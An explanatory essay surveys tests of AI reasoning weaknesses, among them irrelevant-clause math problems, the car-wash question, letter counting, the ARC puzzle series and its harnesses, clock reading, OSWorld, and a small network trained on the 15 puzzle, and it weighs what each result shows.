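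Apple never published those clauses, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a rerun with new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. The test covered GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. With all 945 usable clauses, the drop was almost the same as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses truly irrelevant. On the questions with those clauses, the drop was between 0 and 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

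Some of the discarded clauses were plainly unfair. In one, three of a basketball player's baskets turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which could change his total. But the sorting also removed a clause about what an item had cost last month, which a careful reader could ignore. A model that misjudges what is relevant when solving a problem may do the same when sorting clauses, so the sorting may have removed hard but fair cases along with the unfair ones. This worry is less serious because a second model kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. Having people answer the questions would be a better check.

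The rerun doesn't show that newer models have overcome the weakness, although its write-up concludes that the 2024 findings no longer describe leading models. GPT-4o, which was in the original study, also did well on the filtered questions, so the improvement came from the choice of clauses. The evidence of progress on rewording is better. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) tested 34 models on high-school problems with new names and contexts but the same numbers. Accuracy fell by 9 to 11% for smaller models and by less for stronger ones.

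### The car question

A question similar to the one about driving to a repair shop spread on social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) put this question to 53 models for Opper, a company that sells access to AI models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason.

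On a single try, 11 models chose to drive. When Wunderlich asked each model ten more times, 5 were right every time, 15 some of the time and 33 never. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten. Even ten out of ten doesn't prove that a model is reliable, because a model that is right 90% of the time will get all ten right in about 35% of such tests (0.9¹⁰). Most of the wrong answers recommended walking because it saves fuel over a short distance. Perplexity's Sonar was right on the first try, but for an absurd reason. It argued that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than the drive. In the next ten tries it gave the same argument but chose to walk.

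Ten thousand people answered the same question online, and 71.5% chose to drive. Only seven models did better. People answered by clicking one of two buttons and had little reason to think hard, so many of their mistakes may have been careless. Still, the result shows that the question is less trivial than it looks.

Small changes to the prompt, the text that the model receives, had large effects. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times with each of several prompts. The model was never right when given only the question. Adding facts about the car, such as where it was parked, raised the rate to 30%, and an instruction to set out the situation and the task before answering raised it to 85%. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100 out of 100 with the same instruction.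 When the instruction was part of a long prompt like those that companies use in products, the model was right in 0 of 20 tries with one prompt and 6 of 20 with another.

One interpretation is that the model has the necessary fact but uses it only when something makes it state the goal. But an instruction could also raise the score by making the model answer "drive" more often in general. To rule this out, a tester needs a matching question whose answer is "walk", such as whether to walk or drive 50 metres to the car wash to buy a gift card.

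In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 everyday scenarios in two versions that differed in one small fact, such as whether the person has to move a couch or a lamp. A hidden requirement rules out the easy option in only one version. Five people judged each version, and Li and colleagues kept only pairs in which the change reversed the preferred choice. They then tested ten models, asking each question seven times.

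The selectivity score S is the share of answers that give the demanding option (such as driving) when it is necessary, minus the share that give it when it isn't. A model that always answered "drive" would get full marks on an ordinary test, but its S would be 0.

| Who answered | Demanding option when necessary | Demanding option when unnecessary | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
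| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

The human result is somewhat inflated, because the same ratings were used to decide which pairs to keep in the test. Still, ordinary scoring overstated the ability of all ten models. It also made some prompts seem to fix the problem. Li and colleagues tested three instructions, including one to list the conditions for reaching the goal, on four models. Only one of the twelve combinations improved S significantly, by 0.04.

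They also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, using seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. The preference for walking faded with distance, much as it did when the errand was a trip to a coffee shop. The need to bring the car only made driving more favoured across the whole range. If a model had grasped that the car must be there, it would have preferred driving equally at every distance. Six of the seven preferred walking at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh chose driving throughout, but only because its preference for walking was weak to begin with.

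Whether later models pass depends on the test. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in all ten of Wunderlich's repeated tries. In a later single-try poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, 15 of 29 votes were for driving. In another Opper poll with a changed prompt, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 voted to walk but concluded in its explanation that one must drive. Single answers like these can't show a trend. Li and colleagues tested models as they were in July 2026. When asked about walking across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose to drive only 46% of the time on average. New questions like this one are a better guide than the original car-wash question, which had been public for months by then.

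*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest scores. It tested 12 models on 1,145 questions written to contain a hidden impossibility, such as refuelling an electric car at a petrol station. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of the questions, and GPT-5.5 in 45.5%. Wu and colleagues kept questions because a strong model had failed them, so the scores are useful for comparing models but don't show how often such mistakes occur in ordinary use.

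### Why models miscount letters

The miscounted letters that Karpathy listed in 2024 have a more ordinary explanation. Before a language model receives any text, other software splits it into tokens, which are chunks of letters that often occur together. Using whole words would make the list of tokens too long, and using single letters would require the model to make too many predictions. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) gives the example of "strawberry", which becomes "str", "raw" and "berry". The network then receives each token as numbers, without its spelling.

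To count the r's, the model must have learned from its training text which letters each token contains, and people seldom write that down. Someone who had learned English only by ear would have the same trouble. They might get the number of r's wrong even if they understood the word perfectly and were good at counting.

Researchers can test this explanation by changing how the text is split while leaving the question the same. In *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024), models counted letters in strings of one repeated letter, which the software normally merges into tokens of two to four letters. Adding separators between the letters made each letter its own token. Accuracy varied substantially with how the text was split. A lack of reasoning ability would not explain this difference, because the counting task stayed the same.

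Tokens explain only part of these errors. On *CharBench* (2025), a set of tasks about the letters in words, models were right about half the time on average. In the counting tasks, their accuracy depended more on how many times the letter occurred than on how the word was split into tokens. So models were also poor at keeping count, which separators alone would not fix. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the strawberry mistake as one that models made "until recently". A model that writes the word out letter by letter before counting avoids most of the difficulty.

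### "The Illusion of Thinking" and the reply to it

Limits on output can also make a model look worse than it is. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), a second study from Apple, used puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The study compared models trained to reason at length with standard versions from the same developers, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3.

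On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did at least as well as the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the largest. Giving the models the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't prevent this failure. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models only delay a collapse caused by the same fundamental limitations.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which a human co-author credits mostly to Anthropic's model Claude Opus, attributes the models' failures to the way the puzzles were marked. A tower of N disks needs 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so fifteen disks need 32,767. At about ten tokens per move, that solution would take roughly 330,000 tokens, more than the models could produce, and some of them wrote that they were stopping because the list was too long. Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution,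 but models were still marked as failing them. When the testers asked for a short program that would print the moves for fifteen disks, models did well.

The reply explains the results for the largest towers, but accuracy had begun to fall at around eight disks, where the list of 255 moves fits easily within the output limit. Occasional mistakes at a constant rate could account for much of that fall. If a model gets each move right with a probability of 99.9%, it completes 77% of towers with eight disks, 36% with ten and under 2% with twelve. The method is the same at every size, but the score falls steeply because one wrong move makes the whole answer wrong. A person writing out a thousand moves by hand would probably make a mistake too.

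A program for the Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks, so writing one may require little more than memory. Shojaee and colleagues also compared puzzles, and found that a model could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but no more than about 5 in the river crossing, which takes far fewer moves to solve. At small sizes, neither output limits nor impossible puzzles explain that difference. They suggested that larger river-crossing problems are rare on the web, which would fit the uneven-training explanation.

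### A misread question, a habit or a missing faculty

The kiwi and car experiments show that models often fail a close variant of a problem they can solve. One possible cause is that the model reads the question differently from the person who wrote it. Someone who mentions that five kiwis were small may not want to count them, so a model that subtracts them has reasoned correctly about a slightly different question. But this can't explain all the mistakes in the Apple study. One problem was to work out what Liam should pay for school supplies now, and it included the detail that prices had been 10% lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview took 10% off today's prices and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

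A learned habit explains the car question better. Most advice about short distances recommends walking, and the distance experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that this association largely determines the answer, whatever the errand. The models often have the knowledge they need. Wu and colleagues revisited cases where a model had recognized the problem but carried on anyway, and found that it often stated the relevant fact once they removed the misleading framing. They report that one model, GLM-5.1, went ahead with the impossible task 86% of the time even after explicitly recognizing the trap. Such habits would come from training, and training on counterexamples might correct them.

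Critics can answer that intelligence includes the ability to override a habit when it doesn't fit the situation. Dreyfus called the ability to tell what matters in a problem from what doesn't "essence/accident discrimination", and both experiments test something very like it. If models lacked this ability in general, they should do badly wherever a hidden requirement conflicts with an obvious cue. Li and colleagues tested five kinds of requirement. When something had to be present at the destination, like the car, models chose the demanding option 73% of the time. For the other four kinds, such as a service that a shop doesn't offer, they chose it 92% to 100% of the time, so the weakness seems specific to one kind of requirement rather than a sign that the general ability is missing.

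But for every kind of requirement, the models also chose the demanding option in 19 to 28% of answers when nothing required it, compared with about 10% for the human raters. A weakness spread this evenly is closer to what the critics expect, though it could also come from a general tendency toward caution. Either cause would produce the same answers, so researchers would have to look inside the networks to tell them apart.

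## Tests that people find easy, followed across successive models

The car wash polls can't show a trend, but researchers have given successive models the same tests for a few other low points. The best known of these tests is a series of puzzles that François Chollet built to detect one particular missing ingredient. Scores on the puzzles, and on tests of reading a clock and operating a computer, give some idea of whether low points disappear together or one at a time.

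### Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that a test score measures skill, and that skill at any one task depends heavily on what a system's makers built into it and how much practice they gave it. With enough rules or data, they can give it almost any level of skill without making it better at learning. A chess program can beat every human player and still be useless at draughts until somebody programs or trains it to play. In a remark quoted in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), Chollet called intelligence a process and skill "the output of that process".

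He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Without its weighting terms, his formula is roughly

intelligence = average over tasks of D / (P + E)

The score is D/(P + E), where D is how far a task goes beyond what the system has met before, P is the relevant knowledge the system started with, and E is what it took in from practice before reaching a set standard. Suppose two systems become equally good at a new card game, and D is 10 and P is 3 for both. One needs 2 units of practice and scores 10/5 = 2. The other needs 97 and scores 10/100 = 0.1. Both would get the same mark on an ordinary test. This way of scoring underlies the argument that needing separate training for every skill is itself the defect.

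Nobody can calculate the formula for a real system, because it depends on the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would do certain jobs, and no general method exists for finding those programs. Chollet's puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), are a practical substitute. They limit P by relying only on knowledge that young children have, such as what an object is, how to count, and simple geometry. They limit E by giving only a few examples of each puzzle and keeping some puzzles secret.

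### One puzzle in words

Each ARC puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then makes the same change to a new grid.

In one of the easiest puzzles, every grid has three rows of three cells, and each row has one grey cell and two black ones. In the first example, the grey cell is on the right in the top row, in the middle in the second and on the left in the third. The finished grid has a green top row, a yellow second row and a red third row. In another example, the grey cells are all on the right, and the finished grid is entirely green. So a grey cell on the left makes its row red, one in the middle makes it yellow, and one on the right makes it green. If the new grid has its grey cells on the right, left and middle, from top to bottom, the solver must produce a green row, then a red one, then a yellow one,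 with every cell correct.

People see the grids as pictures, but models usually receive them as numbers, with 0 for black and 5 for grey. The top row of the first example becomes 0 0 5.

The examples fit more than one rule. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a program that makes extra versions of this puzzle with wider rows. The program divides each row into thirds and chooses the colour by which third holds the odd cell. That rule also fits every example, but a solver has little reason to think of it. The Dreyfus brothers raised the same difficulty with the series 2, 4, 8. ARC relies on solvers sharing people's preference for the simplest rule that fits.

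A common objection is that a narrow test can't support such a broad conclusion. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), Chollet's approach risks measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. A person who does well on ARC probably reasons well elsewhere, but a model might not, as Mitchell argued about the bar exam.

### The scores on three versions

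| Version | Task | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 2019 | Grid puzzles | 54%, best entry in the 2024 contest | 88%, preview of OpenAI's o3, December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2, March 2025 | Harder grid puzzles | 3.0%, o3, May 2025 | 92.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 | Games without instructions | 0.50%, best model at release | 62.7% or 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

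The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation runs the tests and an annual contest. In 2024 it offered $600,000 to anyone whose program exceeded 85% on 100 secret puzzles, and the best entry reached about 54%. After the contest, the preview version of o3 scored 76% at a low computing setting and 88% at a high one, on a different secret set. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that people averaged 64% on the published evaluation puzzles, which are somewhat easier. "Easy for people" therefore means that some people can solve each puzzle, not that most people solve nearly all of them.

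The o3 preview was one of the first generation of models that developers trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Chollet called the result a "genuine breakthrough", but wrote in the same post that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles, which he took as a sign that it differed fundamentally from human intelligence.

The 3.0% on the next version seemed to prove him right. The real drop was a little smaller than it looks, because the o3 that OpenAI released in 2025 was not the preview model and scored lower on the first version too. Even so, 3.0% is extremely low for puzzles in the same format. Contest entries did better in 2025, with a best score of 24% on the secret ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, even though they had far less computing power. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives their budget as $50 for 120 puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the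 field, found systems with similar accuracy whose cost-efficiency differed by more than a factor of 1,000.

By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.5%. Practice on ARC itself probably contributed to progress of this kind, just as someone who practises intelligence tests for a month will do better on a new one. Beger and colleagues note that OpenAI reportedly trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, that Anthropic reportedly did the same with Claude Opus 4.6, and that other developers probably did too. Chollet published those puzzles for training and kept the test puzzles secret, so this isn't cheating. But practice on hundreds of ARC puzzles gives a system experience with the format beyond the few examples that come with each test puzzle, so E, the experience term in Chollet's formula, is larger than those examples suggest.

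### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced static puzzles with turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls and how to win by trial and error. In its report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the Foundation predicted that the games would require new AI capabilities, including exploration, planning, memory and working out the goal.

The score depends on efficiency as well as success. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines action efficiency as the number of moves a player needs to solve an unfamiliar game, so a system that finishes a game after many wasted moves can score low. The Foundation tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and people solved all of the games. The human baseline for each level was the median number of moves among those who finished.

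At ARC-AGI-3's release in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. In late July, Claude Opus 5 reached about 30%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done very well on ARC-AGI-2, scored 7.8%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In a second test that day, with the same games but a different harness, it scored 99.9%. A harness is the software that passes information to a model during a test and manages its memory.

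At each move, the harness sends the model a record of the game so far. With the Foundation's Standard harness, the model carries forward notes it chooses to keep. With the Provider Adapter harness, the model also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software compresses the record when it gets long. The table gives Astra's scores at different reasoning efforts, which are settings for how much it reasons before each move.

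| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, Astra's score depends heavily on reasoning effort, and it does worse with a little reasoning than with none. With the other harness, effort hardly matters, and the score never falls below 96%. Most likely, Astra can work out the games at any effort setting, and most of its losses on the Standard harness come from losing track of what it has already worked out.

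OpenAI had made this argument in July about its earlier model, Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company wrote that Sol's low scores had puzzled it, since the model had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. The official test discarded the model's reasoning after each move. With its reasoning retained, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that it uses a standardized approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. By September, ARC Prize had decided to publish both kinds of score.

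The Standard harness is better for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although these came from different tests. The like-for-like rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%. The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human players remembered what they had thought a minute earlier. A person who had to rely on notes after every move would do worse too.

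Sol scored 7.8% partly because the software discarded what the model had learned, so the score alone didn't show that Sol was unable to learn new games. Fixing the software still doesn't provide continual learning, because playing a game doesn't change Astra's network.

### What the puzzle-makers concluded

With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline leaves out people who gave up, which makes it harder to beat. ARC Prize said it had expected action efficiency to still separate people from machines even after machines could finish the games. It now thinks that leading models generally play within the range of human efficiency once they have grasped how a game works.

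Records of Astra's play show that it wrote itself notes in a compact code of its own, such as "retract10 to2". The notes listed where objects were, how they affected each other and which changes to make in what order, so Astra was probably not relying on blind trial and error.

Greg Kamradt, the Foundation's president, said in OpenAI's announcement that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The Foundation called the result meaningful progress towards generalization but declined to call Astra an artificial general intelligence, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for that was lacking. The Foundation pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and that it had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not be proof of artificial general intelligence.

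Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings from independent researchers that Astra's records depend on heavy prompt optimization. The Foundation's account gives little support to this for ARC-AGI-3. The Provider Adapter retains and compresses the model's own reasoning, and the Foundation mentions no instructions written for particular games.

These results count against the strong conclusions some people had drawn from the earlier failures. A Mind Matters headline from around 2024 claimed that ARC "proves we're not on a path to AGI". As late as March 2026, *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argued that its analysis predicted the persistent difficulty of ARC for large neural networks, because nothing in their design makes them reason systematically. Models of the same broad kind, with more training and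 better handling of their own reasoning, have since done well on all three versions, so the earlier failures, though real, did not show a limit on the method.

In 2024 Chollet concluded only that o3's failures on easy puzzles showed it differed from people and was not a general intelligence. Later models' results could not refute either claim about o3. He also proposed that general intelligence will have arrived when it becomes impossible to make tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This doesn't depend on any single test, so a model's success on one version doesn't show that the standard has been met.

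Developers may have supplied the missing ability, imitated it or found that the test had never measured it, depending on which part of the definition one considers. The test was built to measure how efficiently a player uses E, the practice within each game. Astra is more efficient than the median player, so models now seem able to learn small, rule-bound games quickly. *ARC-AGI-3* counts only moves, which it describes as an "opinionated decision" to fold data, time, computation and risk into one number. That number leaves out P, what a system learned before the game began. Astra brought the results of an enormous amount of text and practice, the human players brought childhood, evolution and in many cases years of video games, and nobody has measured either.

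The costs differ too. Astra's best-scoring run on the full set cost about $19,000. The Foundation paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

A model could also solve these puzzles without using the idea the designer had in mind. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute has studied this in two papers, both accepted for the NeurIPS conference in 2026. The group distinguishes performance (the score) from competence (the ability the score is meant to reflect).

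Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles about 16 basic concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". They tested o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each model for its rule as well as its answer. When given the puzzles as numbers, o3 got 77.1% right, slightly better than the 73% people got with pictures. The group then sorted the rules by hand.

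In one puzzle, the task is to remove the top and bottom objects, and a person wrote exactly that. Gemini sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removed the first two. The numbers were only labels for the colours. Gemini's rule fit the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, where the answer is the colour in the middle, Claude found the values that appear least often and returned the second smallest, which happened to be right.

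With tools for running code, about 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify, so the true share could be anywhere from 7% to about 26%. The models also received rows of digits, which people did not see. People given the digits might use them too, and the group acknowledges that nobody has tested this.

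People's rules were much more likely to mention objects and shapes, while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and values. A system that reads grids as numbers would probably describe them this way, and the human-comparison explanation accounts for it easily. The difference still matters in practice, because a rule about digits fails when the digits change. The group's preliminary experiments suggest that models had also overfitted to the usual number codes on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

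When the group gave o3 the same puzzles as pictures, its score fell from 77.1% to 5.6%, or to 29.2% when it could run code. With code, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. It often understood what to do but failed to read the grid or draw the answer, so these scores underestimated its competence.

### Five uses of one rule

In the second paper, Beger and colleagues reason that someone who has really learned the rule about grey cells should be able to do more with it than fill in one grid, so they set five further tests for each puzzle. A model has to write a program that carries out the rule, judge which of five new pairs of grids obey it, invent a new pair, repair a damaged pair, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting one. Software checks all the answers. They used the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 50 new puzzles that they wrote themselves.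 The table shows percentages of puzzles.

| Model | Ordinary test, public puzzles | All five tests, public puzzles | Ordinary test, new puzzles | All five tests, new puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 58.2 | 45.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 | 64.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 31.0 | 6.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 | 24.0 | 1.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 17.0 | 2.0 |

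Part of this large drop comes from requiring a solver to pass every test. If a solver passes each of five tests 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it passes all five only 59% of the time. The models passed all five more often than they would have with independent errors, because puzzles that were easy in one test tended to be easy in the others.

To see whether variety exposes more failures than repetition, the group took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test. Five different tests found at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, and the same test given five times found one in 20.2%. Without the test of inventing a new pair, the difference nearly disappears, at 15.0% against 14.4%. Most of what the method detects therefore seems to be ordinary unreliability. That unreliability still matters, since GPT-5.4 failed at least once on 15 of the 20 puzzles when the group tried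 ten new sets of questions on each.

The paper's strongest claim is that models contradict rules they have correctly written down. On the public puzzles, when a model's program was right on a puzzle's own examples, it agreed with the model's answer in another test 99.1% of the time if that answer was right and 21.1% of the time if it was wrong. This contrast is nearly automatic, because a correct program will disagree with any wrong answer. The paper's counts can be used to calculate something more useful, which is how often models failed on puzzles for which they had written a correct program. On the public puzzles, they misclassified 7% of pairs, invented a faulty pair 16% of the time and failed to work backwards 10% of the time. On the new puzzles, these figures were 19%, 40% and 30%.

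A person who could write such a program would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but nobody has checked. The group had no proper human sample. It kept a new puzzle if at least one of the two or three colleagues who tried it got the answer. This shows that the puzzle can be solved, but it is little evidence of how most people would do on all five tests. The group also ran most models at low reasoning effort to save money. Claude's score on all five tests fell from 37.6% to 21.8% with no reasoning budget, so the other models might have scored higher with more reasoning.

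On the new puzzles, the models accepted between 47% and 71% of the wrong answers that people had given or designed. These mistakes are plausible, and some may follow a different rule that also fits the examples, so accepting one isn't always careless.

The drop in scores from public to new puzzles is harder to dismiss. On the ordinary test alone, GPT-5.4 fell from 84% to 31% and Claude from 88% to 64%. The group judged the new puzzles harder than those in ARC-AGI-1, which explains some of the drop, and familiarity with the public puzzles probably explains some of the rest. The five models are older than those with the best results on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. Running the same tests on Astra would show whether its ability to learn a game carries over to explaining, checking and reversing a rule.

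### Reading clocks

Reading an analogue clock takes three steps: find the hands, tell the short one from the long one, and turn their angles into a time. Mixing up the hands turns ten past six into about half past two. A careful reader would notice the mistake, because at half past two the short hand should be midway between 2 and 3.

ClockBench tests whether models can tell the time from pictures of clock faces in many designs. When Alek Safar published it in September 2025, the best model got 13.3% right and people got about 90%. Stanford's 2026 AI Index reports 50.1% for the best model. That is a large gain within months, but models are still far behind people at a skill children learn in primary school.

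Clocks are a test of the uneven-training explanation. Most photographs of watches come from advertisements, which usually set the hands at about ten past ten, so a model learns little about other times from ordinary pictures. But software can draw any number of clocks and label each with the correct time. If data and checkable rewards were all that mattered, a developer could easily fix this weakness. It may have lasted because few customers need a model to read clocks.

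A 2025 experiment suggests that failures at reading clocks are not simple to fix. Tairan Fu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 extra training on pictures of clocks. The model improved on clocks like those in its training, but had trouble when the researchers changed the look of the dial or the hands. This fits the critics' view that something is missing, since a person who can read one clock can read nearly all of them. But it was one experiment on an older model, and training on a wider variety of clocks might have worked better.

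The clock results also resemble those on the picture version of ConceptARC, where o3 often identified the rule but couldn't read the grid, and those on tests with overlapping circles and crossing lines. A shared difficulty with exact positions in images could explain all of these low scores. That would be a missing ability, but a much narrower one than general intelligence, and better image processing could supply it.

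### Operating a computer

OSWorld, which Tianbao Xie and colleagues published in 2024, tests AI models on 369 tasks in ordinary programs on a working desktop computer, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. The model sees the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard, and a script checks whether the computer ended up in the right state. People completed about 72% of the tasks, and the best model at the time completed about 12%.

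In January 2025 OpenAI reported a score of 38.1% for an agent it had trained by reinforcement learning to work from screenshots. By March 2026 it was reporting 75.0% for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version of the test, slightly above the human score. This is roughly what the uneven-training explanation predicts. Scripts can mark the tasks automatically, companies want to sell agents that use software, and scores rose as developers trained models for this work.

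As with ARC, the test measures more than its name suggests. Epoch AI examined the tasks in 2025 and found that a system could do about 15% of them just by typing commands, and that Python scripts could do much of the work in another 30%. A model that programs well can therefore gain many points without getting better at finding buttons on a screen. This matters to anyone who treats the score as evidence that models have learned to see and act as people do, though not to someone who only wants the job done.

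OSWorld 2.0 has since come out, and its scores can't be compared directly with those from the first version. Companies also quote results that outsiders can't check. According to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*, OpenAI claimed in October 2026 that GPT-6.1 Terra fills in forms and moves through software more than three times as fast as its flagship. OpenAI also reported that the error rate on an internal benchmark had fallen from 53.6% for the previous Terra model to 16.7%. These results don't show how well such agents do in real workplaces.

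### Together or one at a time

The dates mostly support the view that models catch up with people on one test at a time. Models passed the average human score on ARC-AGI-1 in late 2024, while they still failed nearly all of ARC-AGI-2 and completed well under half of the tasks in OSWorld. They reached the human level on OSWorld in early 2026, when the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was about 0.50% and models still read clocks correctly only about half the time. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had almost mastered one kind of ARC puzzle but scored 7.8% on the next. If any of these models had gained a single ingredient missing from earlier ones, its other scores should have jumped as well.

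A weaker version of the missing-ingredient view fits the results better. Training models to reason at length came just before most of these gains and may have been necessary for all of them, with each task also needing something else, such as practice with screenshots, a way to keep earlier reasoning, or sharper vision. That would resemble the spread of learned networks after 2012, which helped with vision, translation and Go in different years and with different additions. It would also mean that models already have much of the missing ingredient. This can't be tested with the published scores, because the models differ in many ways at once.

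The order in which these gaps close also depends on who chooses the tests. ARC's designers look for puzzles that current models fail, so models score near zero on each new version, and that score is weak evidence of how many weaknesses remain. How long each version lasted is better evidence. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 about sixteen months and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months. A critic who says that new weaknesses appear as fast as developers fix old ones would have to explain why these times got shorter, at least for puzzles of this type.

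ARC Prize is considering basing its next tests on open-ended innovation and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves, both of which most people would also find hard.

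## Experiments on what networks learn internally

On the ARC puzzles, models sometimes wrote a correct program for a rule and then made mistakes when judging grids by the same rule. Two different kinds of system could behave like this. One knows a general rule but sometimes slips when applying it, like a pupil who knows to carry the one but occasionally forgets. The other has a large stock of shortcuts, like a pupil who has noticed that two numbers in the seventies add up to about 150 and that numbers ending in 6 and 8 have a sum ending in 4. Both pupils might score 95%. The first will do better if she checks her work, but checking won't help the second if his shortcuts give the wrong number.

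To tell the two apart, some researchers train small networks from scratch on data they know completely. Others alter parts inside larger networks to see what changes.

### A network that solves hard puzzles and fails easy ones

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model to play the 15 puzzle. The player slides fifteen numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame with one empty square until the tiles run in order from 1 to 15.

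He first made up a language of 17 tokens: one for each tile, one for the empty square, and a full stop that means the puzzle is solved. Every text begins with 16 tokens that give the starting board. After that, each token names the next tile to move. If only the 15 is out of place, one square to the right of where it belongs, the correct continuation is "15" and a full stop.

Bhatia generated a million random boards, solved each one with an ordinary algorithm, and trained the network to predict the next token of these solutions. The network never saw any human language. On 3,000 boards it hadn't seen, it reproduced the algorithm's exact moves 2,996 times, found another solution twice and failed twice. It can't have done this by memorizing boards, because it had trained on only one in ten million of the about 10.5 trillion possible arrangements.

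Then he gave it a board that was one move from finished. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. When he gave it a finished board, where the right answer is just a full stop, it failed in the same way. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

The reason is that random boards are almost always well scrambled. About one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, and only three boards are solved or one move away. The chance that any of those three began a training text is about one in 3.5 million. A full stop therefore almost certainly never came straight after the starting board in the training texts, so training the network on those texts gave it no reason to predict one there.

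Yet the network had seen nearly finished boards a million times, because every solution passes through one just before its last move. In the tests it played that last move correctly thousands of times, and had trouble only when the same position came at the start of a text. If it had been following the rule of looking at the tiles and stopping when they are in order, how the position arose wouldn't have mattered. Its moves must therefore depend partly on something besides the tiles, such as how far along the solution is.

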